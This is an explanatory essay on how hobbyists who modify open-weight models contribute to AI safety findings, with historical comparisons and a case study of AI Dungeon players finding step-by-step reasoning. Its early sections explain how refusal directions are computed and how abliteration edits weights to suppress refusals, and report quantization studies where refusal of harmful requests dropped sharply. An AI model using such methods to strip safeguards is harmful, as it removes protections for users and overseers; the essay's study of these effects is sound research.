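# What hobbyists who modify AI models have contributed to AI safety findings

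## Who modifies open models, and what they do to them

An open-weight model is an AI model with published weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which anyone can download and change. Well-known open-weight language models include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1. Once a company has published weights, it cannot recall them and has little control over what people do with the copies. Thousands of people outside AI companies and universities download these models, modify them and post the results. They train a model to write horror stories, shrink it to fit on a laptop, or remove its tendency to refuse requests.

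Some of this tinkering bears on AI safety, since anyone who removes a model's refusals in an afternoon has learned something about how shallow those refusals were. It is harder to establish whether hobbyists discover such things or mainly spread and refine what professional researchers found first. The answer depends on who saw something first, who tested it, who explained it, and what counts as a discovery. A safety-relevant finding is a result that changes what developers, evaluators or regulators should believe about a model's risks or safeguards. By that standard, showing that a model's refusals can be removed in an hour would be a finding if developers had supposed it took months. Releasing one more uncensored model (the community's name for a model altered so that it seldom refuses) is not a finding, because everybody knows that such models exist.

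### What there is to change

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through dozens of layers, each of which transforms them using its own weights. From the last list it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process. The lists passed between layers are the model's internal activity and change with every prompt, but the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. Someone who has the model on their own machine can alter either the weights or the internal activity.

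Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. For each example, the training program measures the probability the model assigns to the desired reply, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. Adjusting every weight takes expensive hardware, so people with one graphics card often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA freezes a table of weights W and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to W to give W′ = W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent as many.

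Merging requires no further training. One person fine-tunes a model for code, another fine-tunes the same parent for fiction, and a third averages the two sets of weights number by number. The average of two good models isn't guaranteed to be good, so people usually try the merged model to find out.

Quantization means storing a model's weights with less precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, describes the formats of llama.cpp, a free program that runs models on ordinary computers. The simplest 4-bit format divides the weights into blocks of 32. It stores one scale, s, for each block and a whole number, q, between −8 and 7 for each weight. When the model runs, the program rebuilds each weight as s × q. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.071 is stored as 4 and rebuilt as 0.08. Almost every rebuilt weight is slightly wrong. Kurt took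 a version of Llama 3.1 that filled about 15 gibibytes and made a widely used kind of 4-bit copy, which was 69 per cent smaller. Its average score on five standard tests fell from 69.5 to 69.2. The most aggressive 3-bit copy was 77 per cent smaller than the original, but its score on mathematical word problems fell from 78 to 68.

People can also change a model's behavior without editing its weights, by adding a pattern called a control vector to its internal activity while it runs. The vector strengthens or weakens a trait. If h is the list of numbers at some layer and v is the control vector, the program replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α weakens the trait. A common way to get v is to run the model on prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that do not, average the activity for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The same subtraction,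 done with harmful and harmless requests, yields a refusal direction, a pattern that largely determines whether the model refuses. Abliteration, a word the community coined, suppresses refusals by editing the weights so that the layers can no longer produce that pattern. Many people instead want to change the model's persona, the character it plays when it answers, which by default is a polite assistant.

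### Where they gather, and who counts as a hobbyist

Hobbyists' busiest public meeting place is r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own hardware. The models are on Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than two million. Role-play groups use models as partners in long improvised stories. Much day-to-day collaboration happens on Discord, a chat service whose conversations don't appear in ordinary web searches.

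The scale of uploading is easier to measure than the number of people involved. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Companies' models accounted for 69 per cent of downloads up to 2022 and 37 per cent in 2025. Over the same period, the share for models from users with no declared affiliation rose from about 17 to 39 per cent, and the share for those from volunteer communities reached nearly 10 per cent. Quantized models made up 12 per cent of downloads in 2025, models with light, LoRA-type fine-tuning 9 per cent, and merges little more than 1 per cent. These figures cover image generators as well as language models. They come from the most downloaded models of each week, so they largely miss the less popular models, where most experiments end up.

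Longpre and colleagues also describe new intermediaries who repackage other people's models. A typical product is *Qwen2.5 14B GGUF*, a Hugging Face page that offers one model in llama.cpp's file format, GGUF. The page lists many sizes, starting at 5.9 gigabytes, with remarks such as "fast, low quality" beside some of them. Despite its name, lmstudio-community, one of the largest repackagers, belongs to a company that makes a desktop program for running models.

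A hobbyist is someone who modifies models outside a paid research post. Many hobbyists later take such posts, so it is sensible to go by the position a person held when they did the work. Some cases are still hard to classify. Kadadekar (2026) signs *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* as an independent researcher but gives a New York University email address, so it is unclear whether anyone paid for the research. The developer oobabooga (2026) tests quantized models under a pseudonym and sells the results by subscription. This brings in income from research but is hardly a research post, so oobabooga counts as a hobbyist.

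### Life on r/LocalLLaMA

The closest study of people who modify open models is *Open AI in the Wild*, by Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026). They collected posts and comments on r/LocalLLaMA from March 2023, soon after Meta released the first Llama, to January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. After removing bots, deleted items and one-word replies, they had 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments.

No one could read all of that, so the researchers used topic modelling to choose what to read. A program represents the meaning of each post as a list of numbers and groups posts with similar lists. It produced 56 topics, and the researchers kept 23 that were relevant to their questions. They drew heavily discussed threads from those topics, and one researcher read and labelled the comments. The size of this sample is uncertain because Lee and colleagues give it as 134 posts and 2,270 comments when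 they describe their method, but as 124 posts and 14,813 comments in their statistics. The topic list in their appendix adds up to 132 posts. Whatever its size, the sample consists of busy threads labelled by one person, so it is good evidence of what kinds of things happen on the forum but weak evidence of how often they happen.

Members' first motive was control. One complained that unannounced updates to a commercial service had broken their work, whereas a model on one's own disk stays as it is. Privacy mattered too. One member used a model in therapy and could not send patients' words to an outside company. Experiments were also cheap for people who already owned the hardware. One member estimated that processing eight billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, against $400 from the cheapest online provider, though another calculated that a new Apple computer would have to run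 at full capacity for six years to pay for itself. Members also found content filters paternalistic and wanted uncensored models for uses such as horror fiction and erotic role-play.

According to the appendix, the researchers applied the label "tinkering" 284 times, "cost" 144 times and "privacy" 129 times, but "role-play" only 42 times and "censorship" only 34. These counts depend on which threads they picked, but they do not suggest that the community exists mainly to defeat safeguards.

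Lee and colleagues report that members saw little risk in letting everyone fine-tune freely. Members argued that bad actors would exist with or without open models, and that banning the models from trusted sites would only drive people to less secure sources. The appendix shows a more even split, with 14 comments under "perceived risk high" and 14 under "perceived risk low". The example it prints of high perceived risk is about companies that sell artificial companionship and harvest the data. Someone could worry about those vendors without worrying about the misuse of open weights, though the other 13 comments may raise different concerns. Members seldom discussed risk at all.

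The study describes how members build on each other's work without anyone coordinating them. It usually begins when someone posts something valuable but incomplete. One member released WizardVicunaLM, a model fine-tuned with a new training method, in a single size, and commenters asked for others. The member lacked the computing power to make them, so several others donated theirs, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, and shared them in quantized form. In other threads, experienced users accused a poster of choosing flattering benchmarks, or described cases where a praised model had failed them, and the poster usually ran new tests or released an improved version. When updates to llama.cpp kept breaking people's set-ups, one member started KoboldCpp, a separate version intended to be stable.

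### An example: testing quantized models

A person who uploads a 4-bit copy of a model often cannot say how much the copy has lost, and the forum has put a good deal of effort into finding out. In one thread in the sample, a member suspected that quantization did more harm to the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 than to the 70-billion-weight version, and asked whether others had noticed. *Quantizing Llama 3 8B seems more harmful*, a set of research notes on the thread, records the replies. One commenter agreed, and had seen the worst trouble with prompts full of dense information, but conceded that the impression was hard to trust without "proper statistics". Another blamed the number format in which Meta had trained the model. Others thought that Llama 3 made fuller use of its weights' precision than earlier models had, so rounding lost more information. Somebody linked to an academic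 paper that had measured the effect. The replies partly confirmed the member's suspicion, but the thread produced no experiment to decide between the two explanations.

In other threads, people did take measurements. When one member compared several levels of quantization, others added their own results for 8-, 6-, 5- and 4-bit copies. One of them ran a quantized Qwen model through the original poster's test of 410 computer science questions, using different software, and reported 268 correct answers. A result that holds up under different software is less likely to be an accident of the software. Such repetition was rare, and Lee and colleagues labelled 4 comments as adding data to someone's post and 101 as sharing personal experience.

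Hugging Face's discussion pages contain similar exchanges. In *Request to bring back Q4_1*, a participant timed two 4-bit formats on four sets of multiple-choice questions and found the opposite of what the request claimed. On the page of a fine-tuned Qwen model, the user ubergarm reported that the model scored 51.7 on a set of computer science questions, compared with 59.5 for its parent model, and added that the instructions given to the model might explain the gap.

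Some hobbyist testing has since become much more systematic. In April 2026, oobabooga used KL divergence to compare 87 quantized versions of one Qwen model, from seven uploaders, with the original. At each point in a text, the original model gives every possible next token a probability p, and the quantized copy gives it a probability q. The divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all tokens, and it is zero only when the two models assign identical probabilities. As localbench's *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark* explains, this compares the two models directly, whereas the older measure, perplexity, only scores one model against a text.

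Such care is needed because the community's alarms are sometimes false. Red Hat (2024), a software company, ran more than half a million evaluations and traced users' worries about quantization to oversensitive tests, models that reacted badly to small differences in prompt formatting, and poorly tuned quantization methods. Its own quantized models showed no discernible loss on average. The company had an interest in that result, but an amateur comparison could easily contain the errors it names.

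All these tests measure whether the copy is as capable as the original. Oobabooga's benchmark covers coding, chat, tool use, science, non-Latin scripts and long documents, but not harmful requests. To see what such tests miss, Kadadekar measured both quality and safety for 51 combinations of model and quantization format. In nine of them, quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The worst case was a small Llama model whose quality score rose by 8 points while its refusal rate fell by 68. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two formats common on graphics cards. The other two were GGUF files at 2 and 3 bits, so the 4-bit GGUF copies that hobbyists favour did comparatively well. No model had more than about 7 billion weights, and other language models did the judging.

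Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, adds that a 4-bit copy may refuse either more or less than the original, depending on how someone built it. These results meet the definition of a safety-relevant finding because an evaluator who has tested the published model cannot assume that the copy on people's laptops will refuse the same requests. Hobbyists had made and compared such copies for years and had the means to notice changes in refusals, although capability scores would not have shown them.

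### The chances of finding something

The setting is promising in some respects. There are many testers, with 61,408 people commenting in the forum's archive between 2023 and 2025, although the typical person in the sample commented once. They have full access to the weights, so they can change one thing, hold everything else fixed and look at the internal activity. Customers of a commercial service can do none of this, and they cannot be sure the model will be the same tomorrow. Hobbyists also use models in unusual ways. Kadadekar's safety tests consist of single exchanges, while a role-player may keep a model in character for a whole evening and so see behaviour that no short test would bring out. Hobbyists have their own reasons to solve the problems they run into and to share the solutions, as the theory of user innovation predicts.

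Hobbyists can seldom afford proper controls. Quesma, a software company, spent about $3,000 testing the quantized versions of a single model. The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running AI on a budget, keeps costs down by using fewer than a thousand questions per model, but small samples make it hard to tell a modest effect from chance.

Motive matters as well as money. Someone who regards refusals as a defect will see a copy that refuses less as an improvement, and has no reason to report it as a warning. Lee and colleagues found this attitude among forum members, who sought out the ability to undo safety training and counted it as a benefit. The study does not show how often the forum still uncovered something about risk, because its three research questions concerned openness, adoption and collaboration.

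Hobbyists' records are scattered and often incomplete. Ubergarm's scores are on Hugging Face, but the fuller account of them is on Reddit, and oobabooga's results are behind a paywall. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), an analysis of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, found that the descriptions of modified models tend to be shorter than those of the models they were made from, and rely more on templates and automatic text. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites one survey in which 96 per cent of models had at least one important item of metadata missing or wrong, and another in which only 14 per cent disclosed their training data. A hobbyist may therefore have noticed an effect before any researcher did but left no dated description of it, in which case a later academic paper would appear to be the first report.

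## What amateur science and independent security research lead us to expect

Outsiders contributed to technical fields long before people could download language models. Radio amateurs sent signals across the Atlantic on wavelengths that professionals thought useless, and AIDS patients changed the rules of drug trials. Such cases are reason to expect hobbyists to make real discoveries. They also suggest where hobbyists tend to stop, and why someone else may get the credit.

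### What users know and makers don't

Von Hippel (2005), in *Democratizing Innovation*, divides innovators into users, who expect to benefit from using a product, and manufacturers, who expect to benefit from selling it. In 1978 some windsurfers in Hawaii were trying to outdo each other at jumping waves, but they kept flying off their boards in mid-air and hurting themselves. One of them, Larry Stanley, remembered an experimental board with footstraps and tried jumping with it. Within a day or two others in the group had put straps on their own boards, and much of what the industry sold later used the idea.

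Users who develop or modify products are fairly common. In the surveys von Hippel collects, between 10 and nearly 40 per cent of users had done so, though about half of the surveys did not aim at a representative figure. The most inventive tend to be lead users, who have a need before most of the market does and stand to gain a lot from meeting it.

Von Hippel's explanation is that some information is "sticky", meaning hard to move from where it arose. In one of his examples, engineers built a machine that used a camera to place components on circuit boards. They tested it on sample boards from the factory, which were all green, but in the factory it failed on light yellow boards. The staff there knew that the colours varied, but not that this mattered, and the engineers never thought to ask. If information is sticky, users should tend to come up with new functions, which depend on knowing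 what people need, and manufacturers should tend to come up with refinements.

Riggs and von Hippel checked this against 64 improvements to two types of scientific instrument. Users had made 82 per cent of the 17 improvements that let an instrument do something new, and manufacturers had made 87 per cent of the 24 that added convenience or reliability. The comparison did not rule out another explanation, that new functions earned manufacturers less money. A later study by Ogawa, which did allow for profit, covered 24 innovations in stock control that the retailer Seven-Eleven Japan and the equipment maker NEC had developed together. Seven-Eleven did more of the design where its own knowledge was harder to pass on.

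However, users invent within a narrow range. In a survey of 291 mountain bikers, 19 per cent had built new or modified equipment. Most of these inventors were solving a problem they had often met themselves, and only 16 per cent said they had learned something new to solve it. A rider who does tricks in mid-air notices that the pedals spin out of reach, and can easily test a fix on the next jump. The same rider would have to take up another kind of cycling to find out what is wrong with its equipment. By the same reasoning, role-players are well placed to study how a model's character drifts over a long conversation, but not to study dangers that never come up in their hobby.

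Von Hippel also found that users often give their inventions away, because secrets seldom last, other people improve a published design, and the inventor gains a reputation. In 1812, for example, the engineer Richard Trevithick left a new high-pressure steam engine unpatented, and engineers at the mines of Cornwall improved it and published their changes in a monthly journal. The mine managers had founded the journal to spread good practice, but its dated reports also let historians trace who had done what, which they can't do with deleted chat messages.

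### Credit and expertise

Scientists also give their results away, and in return they expect other scientists to acknowledge the source. According to Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), this acknowledgement is the only form of private property in science, and scientists distribute it unevenly, giving too much to those who are already famous and too little to those who are unknown. Merton named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have.

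One of his examples is close to an experiment. The biologists Lewontin and Hubby published two joint papers back to back in the same journal. Hubby was listed first on the paper describing the method, and Lewontin on the paper applying it. Lewontin was much better known to readers, and the paper with his name first received about 525 citations, compared with 310 for the other. Lewontin and Hubby attributed the gap to his greater fame, though people may also cite results more than methods.

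S. K. Roy, a student of the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane in India, was in a position closer to a hobbyist's. Haldane thought Roy deserved about 95 per cent of the credit for some experiments on rice, but did not expect him to get it. Because Roy had no doctorate, Haldane thought colleagues would conclude that "either the research is no good, or I did it". Roy at least had Haldane to speak up for him, whereas a pseudonymous forum member usually has no such advocate.

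Credentials are also a poor guide to who knows what. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to add something to a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an informed conversation with people who can. They reject the phrase "lay expert" as a contradiction, since someone who has mastered a subject through experience is an expert, with or without a certificate.

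Collins and Evans take their main example from Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 dropped radioactive fallout on their hills. The farmers knew how their sheep lived on the hills and how rainwater behaved there, and they had farmed for decades near the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant. In some respects they knew more than the government's scientists, but they could not explain it in scientific terms, and the scientists were reluctant to take advice from them. Collins and Evans point out that only one side needed to learn to understand the other for their knowledge to be combined. They put that duty on the scientists, who were better placed to do it.

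The same argument implies limits on what the public can judge. In 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train at high speed into a flask built to carry spent nuclear fuel. Television viewers saw the flask survive, and the board's chairman invited them to conclude that the transport was safe. Other experts replied that this conclusion did not follow because of special features of the test, which viewers could not have spotted. A striking screenshot of a chatbot poses a similar problem, because few people can tell what the output is evidence of without the full prompt, the settings and some idea of how often the model produces such a reply.

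### Patients who changed drug trials

AIDS activists in the United States gained much more influence over research than the Cumbrian farmers did. Epstein (1996), in *Impure Science*, follows them from street protests to seats on the committees that chose which trials to fund. One of the main disputes was about who could enter a trial. Researchers preferred patients who were alike and took no other medicines, because this made a drug's effect easier to see. But many patients were taking whatever drugs they could get. Terry Sutton, an activist who was going blind from a viral eye infection, could not join the trial of one treatment because he had already tried another.

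Activists argued that such rules were cruel and also bad science, since the results would not apply to the people who needed the drug. Some experts were already making the scientific argument. In 1983 the physician Alvan Feinstein had contrasted "fastidious" trials with "pragmatic" ones that accept the messy conditions of ordinary practice. The statistician David Byar held that patients could take other medicines without invalidating the analysis, as long as treatments were assigned at random. Epstein thinks the activists succeeded partly because they supported one side of an existing dispute among experts. They had also taught themselves virology and statistics, and they could claim to speak for the patients, without whom no trial could run.

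In May 1990 a thousand people demonstrated at the National Institutes of Health. Anthony Fauci, who headed the institute in charge of the trials, later put 22 community representatives on the trial committees. Researchers relaxed many of the rules on who could join the trials. The share of new trial subjects who were white fell from 82 per cent in 1988 to 56 per cent in 1994, and Epstein gives activists much, but not all, of the credit for that change.

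AIDS activists had far less influence on the argument about what causes AIDS, where their experience as patients was little help. They also found it harder than expected to run their own trials. The activist Martin Delaney organised a study of a drug called Compound Q with 42 participants and no placebo group, and two participants went into comas during the study. Delaney defended it as closer to real life than official trials, but admitted in 1990 that getting answers took much longer than he had thought.

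John Phair, a researcher on the trials, valued the activists because they could tell which studies patients would accept, but he noticed that some of them lost this sense as they became more expert. Something similar could happen to hobbyists who take research jobs, since part of their value is that they use models differently from professionals.

### Radio amateurs and the short waves

Until late 1912, American radio amateurs could transmit on any wavelength they liked. Licensing then confined most of them to 200 metres, which White explains in *Pioneering Amateurs (1900-1917)* had only a limited range. Professionals thought that long distances required long waves and enormous power. Marconi's transatlantic station near Clifden in Ireland used 300 kilowatts on a wavelength of 6,667 metres, according to *Bridging the Atlantic*, a history of amateurs' transatlantic contacts. The amateurs were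 less sure. In *Continuous Wave Transmission by Amateurs*, Smith (1922) recalls that they had used theories, data and "a few facts" to prove both that one promising technique would work on short waves and that it would not.

They settled the question by trying. On three nights in February 1921, 25 American stations sent agreed signals at agreed times on 200 metres, while some 250 British amateurs listened. Nobody heard anything. RCA Proceedings (2021) lists explanations people offered, including insensitive British receivers and interference from a Royal Navy station, so the silence could have been due to the equipment rather than the wavelength. The Radio Society of Great Britain's *Transatlantic Tests 1* notes that three nights were also too few. Amateurs knew that conditions were better in winter, so they decided to wait for December.

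For the second attempt, the American Radio Relay League, the amateurs' national association, sent Paul Godley, a leading designer of receivers, to Scotland to listen. On 11 December 1921, in Ardrossan, he picked up an amateur station in Greenwich, Connecticut. According to ARRL's *Transatlantic Tests Mark 99th Anniversary* (2020), the League wanted to show that short waves could cover long distances with transmitters of less than one kilowatt. That was less than a three-hundredth of the power at Clifden.

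Few stations tried wavelengths below 200 metres at first, though this was the obvious next step. RSGB's *Transatlantic Tests 4* quotes one writer who found it ridiculous that everybody should crowd onto a single wavelength when there were so many to choose from. John Reinartz designed a receiver that could tune from 200 metres down to 28. Magazines printed the plans, and thousands of people built it. The French amateur Léon Deloy visited the United States in 1923 to study American methods and, back home in late November, made two-way contact with an American station on about 110 metres. Electronics Notes' *First Atlantic Amateur Radio Contacts* records that a London amateur held a contact lasting more than two and a half hours on 8 December. Marconi's company was also testing short waves at sea that year.

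Radio amateurs had shown that a weak short-wave signal could cross an ocean, but not why. Arthur Kennelly and Oliver Heaviside had each suggested in 1902 that a layer of electrically charged air high in the atmosphere might turn radio waves back towards the earth. In December 1924 Edward Appleton and Miles Barnett found good evidence for it. They listened in Oxford while a radio station in Bournemouth slowly changed its wavelength. The signal grew and faded as the wave travelling along the ground fell in and out of step with the wave returning from above, which let them work out the layer's height.

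Short waves travel far because this region, now called the ionosphere, bends them back down, as EBSCO's *Principles of Shortwave Radio Communication Are Discovered* explains. Government scientists in the United States then spent years measuring when and how far short-wave signals would carry. They published the first maps of the ionosphere in 1939, and by 1942 the military was receiving regular forecasts, according to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *December 1901*. Amateurs could already report that a contact had worked, and the physics made it possible to predict whether it was likely to work the next month.

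Radio amateurs worked on the short waves because regulation had left them little else. Similarly, hobbyists with a single graphics card study small, compressed models because their hardware can run little else, and they may find things there that people with better equipment have no reason to look for. The radio amateurs also depended on officials, because they still needed a special permit from the Department of Commerce to follow up their findings below 200 metres.

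Amateur astronomers have had an easier time because their field has settled ways of reporting and crediting discoveries. In August 2019 Gennadiy Borisov spotted a comet with a telescope he had built himself and reported it to the Minor Planet Center, which collects such sightings from around the world. Other observers confirmed it, calculations showed that it had come from outside the solar system, and it now bears his name. Borisov was an unusual amateur because he worked as an engineer at an observatory, but anyone can report a sighting the same way, whereas forum posts about language models don't go through a similar process.

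### How much outsiders find in software

Security has the best measurements of outsiders' contributions, because many software companies pay for reports of flaws. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of records from the programmes for two browsers, Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox. Google had paid roughly $580,000 in 501 rewards and Mozilla about $570,000 in 190, according to iTnews' *Study finds bug bounties an economic incentive*. That averages about $1,160 per reward for Chrome and $3,000 for Firefox.

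Rewarded reports from people outside each company accounted for roughly a quarter of the flaws listed in its security advisories, the notices that tell users what a new version repairs. According to Network Computing, the average cost was $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, compared with about $500 a day for one developer on a browser security team.

Softpedia's *Bug Bounty Programs Are More Cost Effective than Hiring Full Time Researchers* quotes the researchers on a "stark difference" in outside participation between the Chrome and Firefox programmes. Mozilla's programme was older, but outsiders contributed far less to Firefox's advisories than its own staff did, while in Chrome they came close to matching the staff. Access to a product evidently does not by itself determine how much outsiders report, and how a company treats reports may also matter. Many participants received only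 one reward, so a programme that relied on a few top contributors would have missed the bugs they found.

These numbers are more than a decade old, and they cover outsiders, many of whom may have been security professionals. They also leave out every report that a company rejected. That omission is tolerable for browsers, because people mostly agree on what a flaw is. If a web page can read private files on a visitor's disk, the finder, the company and its competitors will all call that a flaw, and the finder can usually prove it with a page that triggers it on demand.

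People often disagree about how a language model should behave. One person sees a refusal to write a gruesome scene as a safeguard, while another sees it as a defect. Some AI companies publish descriptions of how their models should behave, but these describe good judgement in prose, which leaves far more room for argument than a security rule about reading files. A model that three strangers have fine-tuned and merged may have no intended behaviour to depart from.

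A flaw in a model's behaviour is also harder to prove than a software bug, because the same model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. The flaw is usually a matter of how often the model misbehaves, and measuring that takes many trials and something to compare them with. Repair is harder too, because the developer of an open model cannot send a corrected version to nearly all its users the way a browser company can.

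The browser figures are therefore good evidence that outsiders with access to a product will find many problems its makers missed. We cannot use them to estimate what share of the problems in language models hobbyists will find, because there is no agreed list of those problems. The comparison works best for claims about a model that have a clear test, such as whether it can still make sense of a document twice as long as it could handle before.

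### Four questions for each case

Gross argues in *Do disputes over priority tell us anything about science?* that there is no objective moment of discovery, and that scientists decide afterwards what counts as one. If so, the radio amateurs and the physicists could each claim to have discovered long-distance short-wave radio, depending on whether making the contact or explaining it counts as the discovery. It is more useful to ask four narrower questions of every case than to ask who discovered it.

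Establishing who first saw an effect requires a dated, public description that is specific enough for a stranger to recognise the same effect. Private memories may be true, but they cannot settle a dispute about priority.

It matters who tested a claim and how. A test needs a comparison that could go against the person who set it up, as the transatlantic trial of February 1921 did, and preferably one that other people can repeat. Trying something and liking the result is not enough.

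A good explanation identifies a cause and predicts what will happen in conditions nobody has tried yet. A hobbyist with a reliable recipe may not have explained why it works, so an academic who identifies the mechanism a year later has still made a contribution.

Fauci and his committees could act on findings about drug trials, and the Department of Commerce could act on findings about short waves. With an open model, the developer can change the next release and an evaluator can change the tests, but only the people who run the existing copies can do anything about those copies.

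## AI Dungeon players and step-by-step reasoning, 2020

AI Dungeon is a text game in which the player types what their character says or does and a language model writes what happens next. The pseudonymous writer Gwern notes in *GPT 3* that in the summer of 2020 players could use GPT-3, a new OpenAI model, by choosing a setting named Dragon. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, and OpenAI let only selected testers use it directly. In July some players found that it often failed at simple sums when they asked only for the answer, but could get them right if a character in the story worked through them step by step.

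### Why the steps help

In an invented example, a player types "What is 47 × 23?" and the model wrongly replies "961". The player then starts a story about a patient teacher and asks her to work out the same problem aloud. The teacher says that 47 × 20 is 940 and 47 × 3 is 141, which add up to the correct answer, 1,081.

When the model answers directly, it has to begin the answer after one pass through its layers, and it has the same number of layers for a hard sum as for an easy one. If it first writes an intermediate result, such as "940", the text serves as memory because that number becomes part of the input for the remaining steps.

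In *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern adds that if a problem takes n steps and the model gets each one right with probability P, it gets the whole problem right with probability Pⁿ. With five steps, 90 per cent accuracy on each gives 59 per cent overall, while 99 per cent on each gives 95 per cent. Making each step easier can therefore greatly improve the chance of a correct final answer. Gwern also suggests that GPT-3 did not write out its working unprompted because people seldom do so in ordinary text, so a model trained to imitate that text guessed the answer immediately.

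### What the players left behind

Gwern credits the discovery to early users of both AI Dungeon and OpenAI's own service, and lists the surviving evidence in *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*. Some of the earliest items come from 4chan, an anonymous message board. In one thread, players talk to Holo, a wise wolf from a series of Japanese novels. Another item is a screenshot of arithmetic in a story about Lilly, a character from the game *Katawa Shoujo*. The list dates these only by year, but it also includes two Twitter posts by a user named kleptid, dated 17 July 2020.

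That is good evidence that players saw the effect by mid-July, but poor evidence of how well the method worked, because people save screenshots of successes and nobody seems to have counted the failures.

*You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (Zach Robertson, 2020) is the fullest early account. Robertson wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers and first got it to suggest a way of splitting up the task. He then ran two sessions of AI Dungeon side by side, one to pick out the first number and the other to keep a running total. This worked for small sums, but the model struggled with large ones. Robertson described the idea as unoriginal, though he knew of no earlier attempt to carry it out, and said he had almost given up several times.

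Two readers raised good objections in the comments below Robertson's post. One had pasted his opening question into the game and got a useless answer. Robertson replied that the reader had given up too soon and should have kept teaching the model. The other warned that the examples people shared would tend to be those where the human had quietly done much of the work in the prompt. If someone corrects every wrong step until the total is right, the result shows little about what the model can do alone.

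The players also changed two things at once by asking for steps and by putting the request to a clever character. According to Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a summary of a later magazine article, one player on 4chan thought it made sense that you had to talk to the model like a person. But a clever character was evidently not always enough. Another AI Dungeon player tried to teach characters to balance brackets, offering one of them $1,000, and found that they acted stupid even when the story described them as mathematicians. It took controlled experiments to show whether asking for steps would work without a clever character.

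### What the academic papers added

Gwern writes that EleutherAI, a volunteer research group organised on Discord, rediscovered the technique before several academic groups did. An early paper from people close to the enthusiasts was Reynolds and McDonell's *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (February 2021). Researchers usually tested GPT-3 by showing it a few solved examples and then a new question. Reynolds and McDonell showed that a well-written prompt with no examples could do much better, and warned that the usual tests might not reveal what such models could do. The paper's keywords include "serial reasoning".

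*Show Your Work*, a December 2021 paper by Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, most of them at Google, gave the technique its first academic name, the "scratchpad". They fine-tuned models on 100,000 additions of numbers with up to eight digits. They trained some models to give only the answer and others to first write out each column and what to carry. On numbers with nine or ten digits, longer than any in training, the answer-only models failed completely, while the scratchpad models did better the larger they were.

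They also tested a model with 137 billion weights that had no extra training for the task. After seeing four solved examples, it worked out the value of an algebraic expression correctly 8.8 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 20.1 per cent when it wrote out each term in a scratchpad. But when they fine-tuned models to predict the output of real computer programs, using only 374 programming tasks, the scratchpad model solved about 5 per cent of the test tasks and the direct one 10 per cent. After training on thousands more programs, the scratchpad model did much better than the direct one.

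Nye and colleagues tested whether the scratchpad models did better only because their training examples contained more information. They took models that had learned addition with a scratchpad and retrained them to answer directly. The earlier training brought no significant benefit, so the advantage seems to come largely from writing the steps while answering.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, released by Wei, Wang and colleagues in January 2022, made the technique famous. Like the players, they did not change the models' weights. They put eight solved word problems in the prompt, either with only the answers or with a few sentences of working, and compared the results on five families of models, including GPT-3. On a set of difficult school mathematics problems, including the working more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 model and the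 largest version of Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion weights.

These prompts included no character, so the steps could help without one. Wei and colleagues also ruled out some other explanations. When the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, which gave it more computation but no written reasoning, it did about as badly as when it answered directly. It did no better when it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Examples written by other people also helped, so the method did not depend on one person's style.

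They also found that the technique improved results only in models with around 100 billion weights or more, and made most models with fewer than 10 billion worse. This helps explain why game players could find it first. GPT-3 was one of the few models large enough, and AI Dungeon gave access to it to people who would spend an evening trying to get fictional characters to do multiplication.

### Who should get the credit

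Neither Google paper cites a forum post or anything about AI Dungeon. In their main text, Wei and colleagues cite Reynolds and McDonell only for the point that results vary with the wording of a prompt. They cite Nye and colleagues and two earlier projects for the idea of intermediate steps. In one of those earlier projects, from 2017, Wang Ling and colleagues trained models to solve math problems by writing out the reasoning in ordinary language.

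The players seem to have been the first to find that a large general-purpose model could show its working if asked in the right way, without being trained to do so, though the idea of a model doing this was not new. Their finding may have reached Google from the forums through Reynolds and McDonell, but no document shows that anyone at Google took the idea from the players. Google's researchers could easily have reached it themselves, since they knew the earlier work on training models with written solutions, and students are commonly told to show their working.

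Later surveys usually trace step-by-step reasoning to research papers. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) credits Wei and colleagues with proposing chain-of-thought prompting and mentions Nye's group as a forerunner. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Nye and colleagues with the scratchpad. This is fair to the people who tested the method, but it leaves out the players who had described the effect about a year and a half earlier. Researchers did credit a hobbyist in 2023 for a way to make models process longer documents.

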